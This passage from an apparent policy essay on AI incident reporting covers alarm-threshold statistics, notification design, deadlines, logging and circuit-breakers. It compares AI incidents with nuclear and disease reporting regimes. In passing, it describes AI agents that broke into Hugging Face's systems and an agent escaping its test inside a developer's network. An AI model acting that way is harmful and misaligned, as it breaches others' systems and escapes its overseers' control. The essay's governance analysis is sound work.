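|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Both checks must flag the event | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Either check is enough | 9.9 | 96.5 | 9% |

If both checks must agree, most alarms are real, but officials miss about one additional serious event and take longer on every case. The delay could easily do more harm than the missed event, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were inside its systems for only about two days.

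Whether a 15% chance that an alarm is real justifies a first notice depends on what the recipients do with it. After one check there are 5.5 false alarms for each real one, so a precaution is worth taking if its benefit in a real case is more than 5.5 times the loss it causes in a false one. Searching logs and replacing passwords will usually meet that standard. Disconnecting a hospital's network often will not, and publicly accusing another government almost never will. After two checks there is only about one false alarm for every three real ones, so stronger measures become reasonable.

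Officials should therefore send the first notice after one check and ask only for steps that are easy to take and easy to undo. They should mark the notice as provisional, state how likely it is to be wrong, and give a time for the next report. In this example, a country would send about one notice a week and later withdraw most of them. Other governments would have to treat withdrawals as routine, because a country that is embarrassed by each false alarm will start waiting for the second check.

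The second check also needs to be independent. If two analysts read the same incomplete log with the same software, they will probably make the same mistake, and the 77% figure will be wrong. A second check can also reject a correct alarm, which is in effect what happened at OpenAI on 27 June.

Lowering a country's reporting threshold can also reduce the share of alarms that are real. If only 1 event in 1,000 is serious, the same first check produces about 50 false alarms and 0.9 real ones per 1,000 events, so fewer than 2% of alarms are real. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" for each frontier model, arguing that it is safe to release, and then report any event that weakens a claim in that case. This definition captures near misses well and gives staff a document to check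 events against. But developers would have to report within 24 hours, which leaves little time for a second check, and a detailed case could generate many reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts already burden reviewers.

The design of a reporting form can reduce the pressure to be certain. Under the European Commission's draft form for serious AI incidents, reporters first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definite cause in the final report. Sidhu and colleagues also suggest letting reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, which would let readers tell confirmed facts from guesses.

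### Where AI incidents differ

Fallout from a nuclear accident drifts across borders, and anyone with a detector can measure it. Foreign governments have no similar way to detect an AI agent that escapes its test but stays inside its developer's network. Gomez and colleagues conclude that for most kinds of AI incident, only developers can see the early signs, and they have the least incentive to report them. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also warns.

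Outsiders can sometimes find an incident once it reaches them, as Hugging Face did. Gomez and colleagues studied a case in which Russian military intelligence used generative AI to produce fake news. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the campaign, which even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed. But nobody is responsible for searching for such incidents internationally, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that two public incident databases offer no incentive to submit a report. Swedish scientists could use the wind to trace fallout back towards Chernobyl. Evidence of an AI incident is harder to trace because an AI agent's trail may end at a rented server.

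Governments also know much less about AI companies than about reactors and hospitals. They license and inspect nuclear plants, and many run public hospitals and laboratories, but an AI agent's logs belong to the company that ran it. The nuclear convention requires a state to share only the information it has. Under a similar rule for AI, a government could comply by sending almost nothing if its companies had told it nothing.

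An international duty to notify therefore depends on strong national rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether countries have an official reporting channel, a legal duty to use it, coverage of near misses, and arrangements for passing reports on. It also looks for published records of specific incidents that officials have handled since 2024, which is a useful test because a country can have a reporting channel that nobody uses.

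Ortega would go further and give a government agency access to a company's model and documents after an incident, and let it order changes at every company that needed them. He bases this on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. His proposal covers only models released to the public, so it would not have covered the research model behind most of the July attack. He notes that companies could write the same safety case before using a model internally.

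Investigators also need logs to reconstruct what happened, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the memory systems of current AI agents may not keep enough information, especially when many agents work together. Companies could keep more, but the logs may contain users' private data, and attackers can sometimes identify users even after a company has removed their names.

An AI incident can also end before the deadline for reporting it. The health regulations allow a government up to 72 hours from the time it hears of an event, which is longer than the whole intrusion into Hugging Face lasted. Ortega proposes 24 hours, starting when a company discovers the incident. OpenAI discovered this one after the attack had ended, so a shorter deadline would not have helped. For accidental loss of control, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends automatic "circuit-breakers", similar to the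 rules that halt trading when share prices crash. Responders would set these up in advance and could quickly reset them. They would limit the damage while people were still working out whom to tell.

Some AI harms have no clear beginning. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. These harms involve no single accident to report, and a reporting duty triggered by any one of them would apply every day. Gomez and colleagues propose measuring the normal rate and reporting an unusual rise, as banks do with fraud. Public health offices monitor seasonal influenza in much the same way. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, since each now uses its own categories.

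The cause of an AI incident may stay unknown for weeks, as the agents' motive did after the July attack. The nuclear and disease reporting systems don't require a government to know the cause before it sends a warning either. But doctors can isolate patients with an unknown infection, and people can shelter from radiation whatever caused the leak. A government that finds unknown agents in its systems can block their servers and change its passwords, but it can't tell whether the same model is attacking somewhere else.

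A government may also not know whether anyone ordered the attack. INES covers only civilian safety and excludes malicious acts. That would be a poor rule for AI, because officials could not rate an incident until they had ruled out an attacker. The health regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Gomez and colleagues follow them in leaving intent out of their test, since people can rarely establish it in the first hours. Under such a rule, Hugging Face's government could have sent a warning on 16 July without deciding whether the agents belonged to a criminal, a rival state or a company that had lost track of its own experiment.
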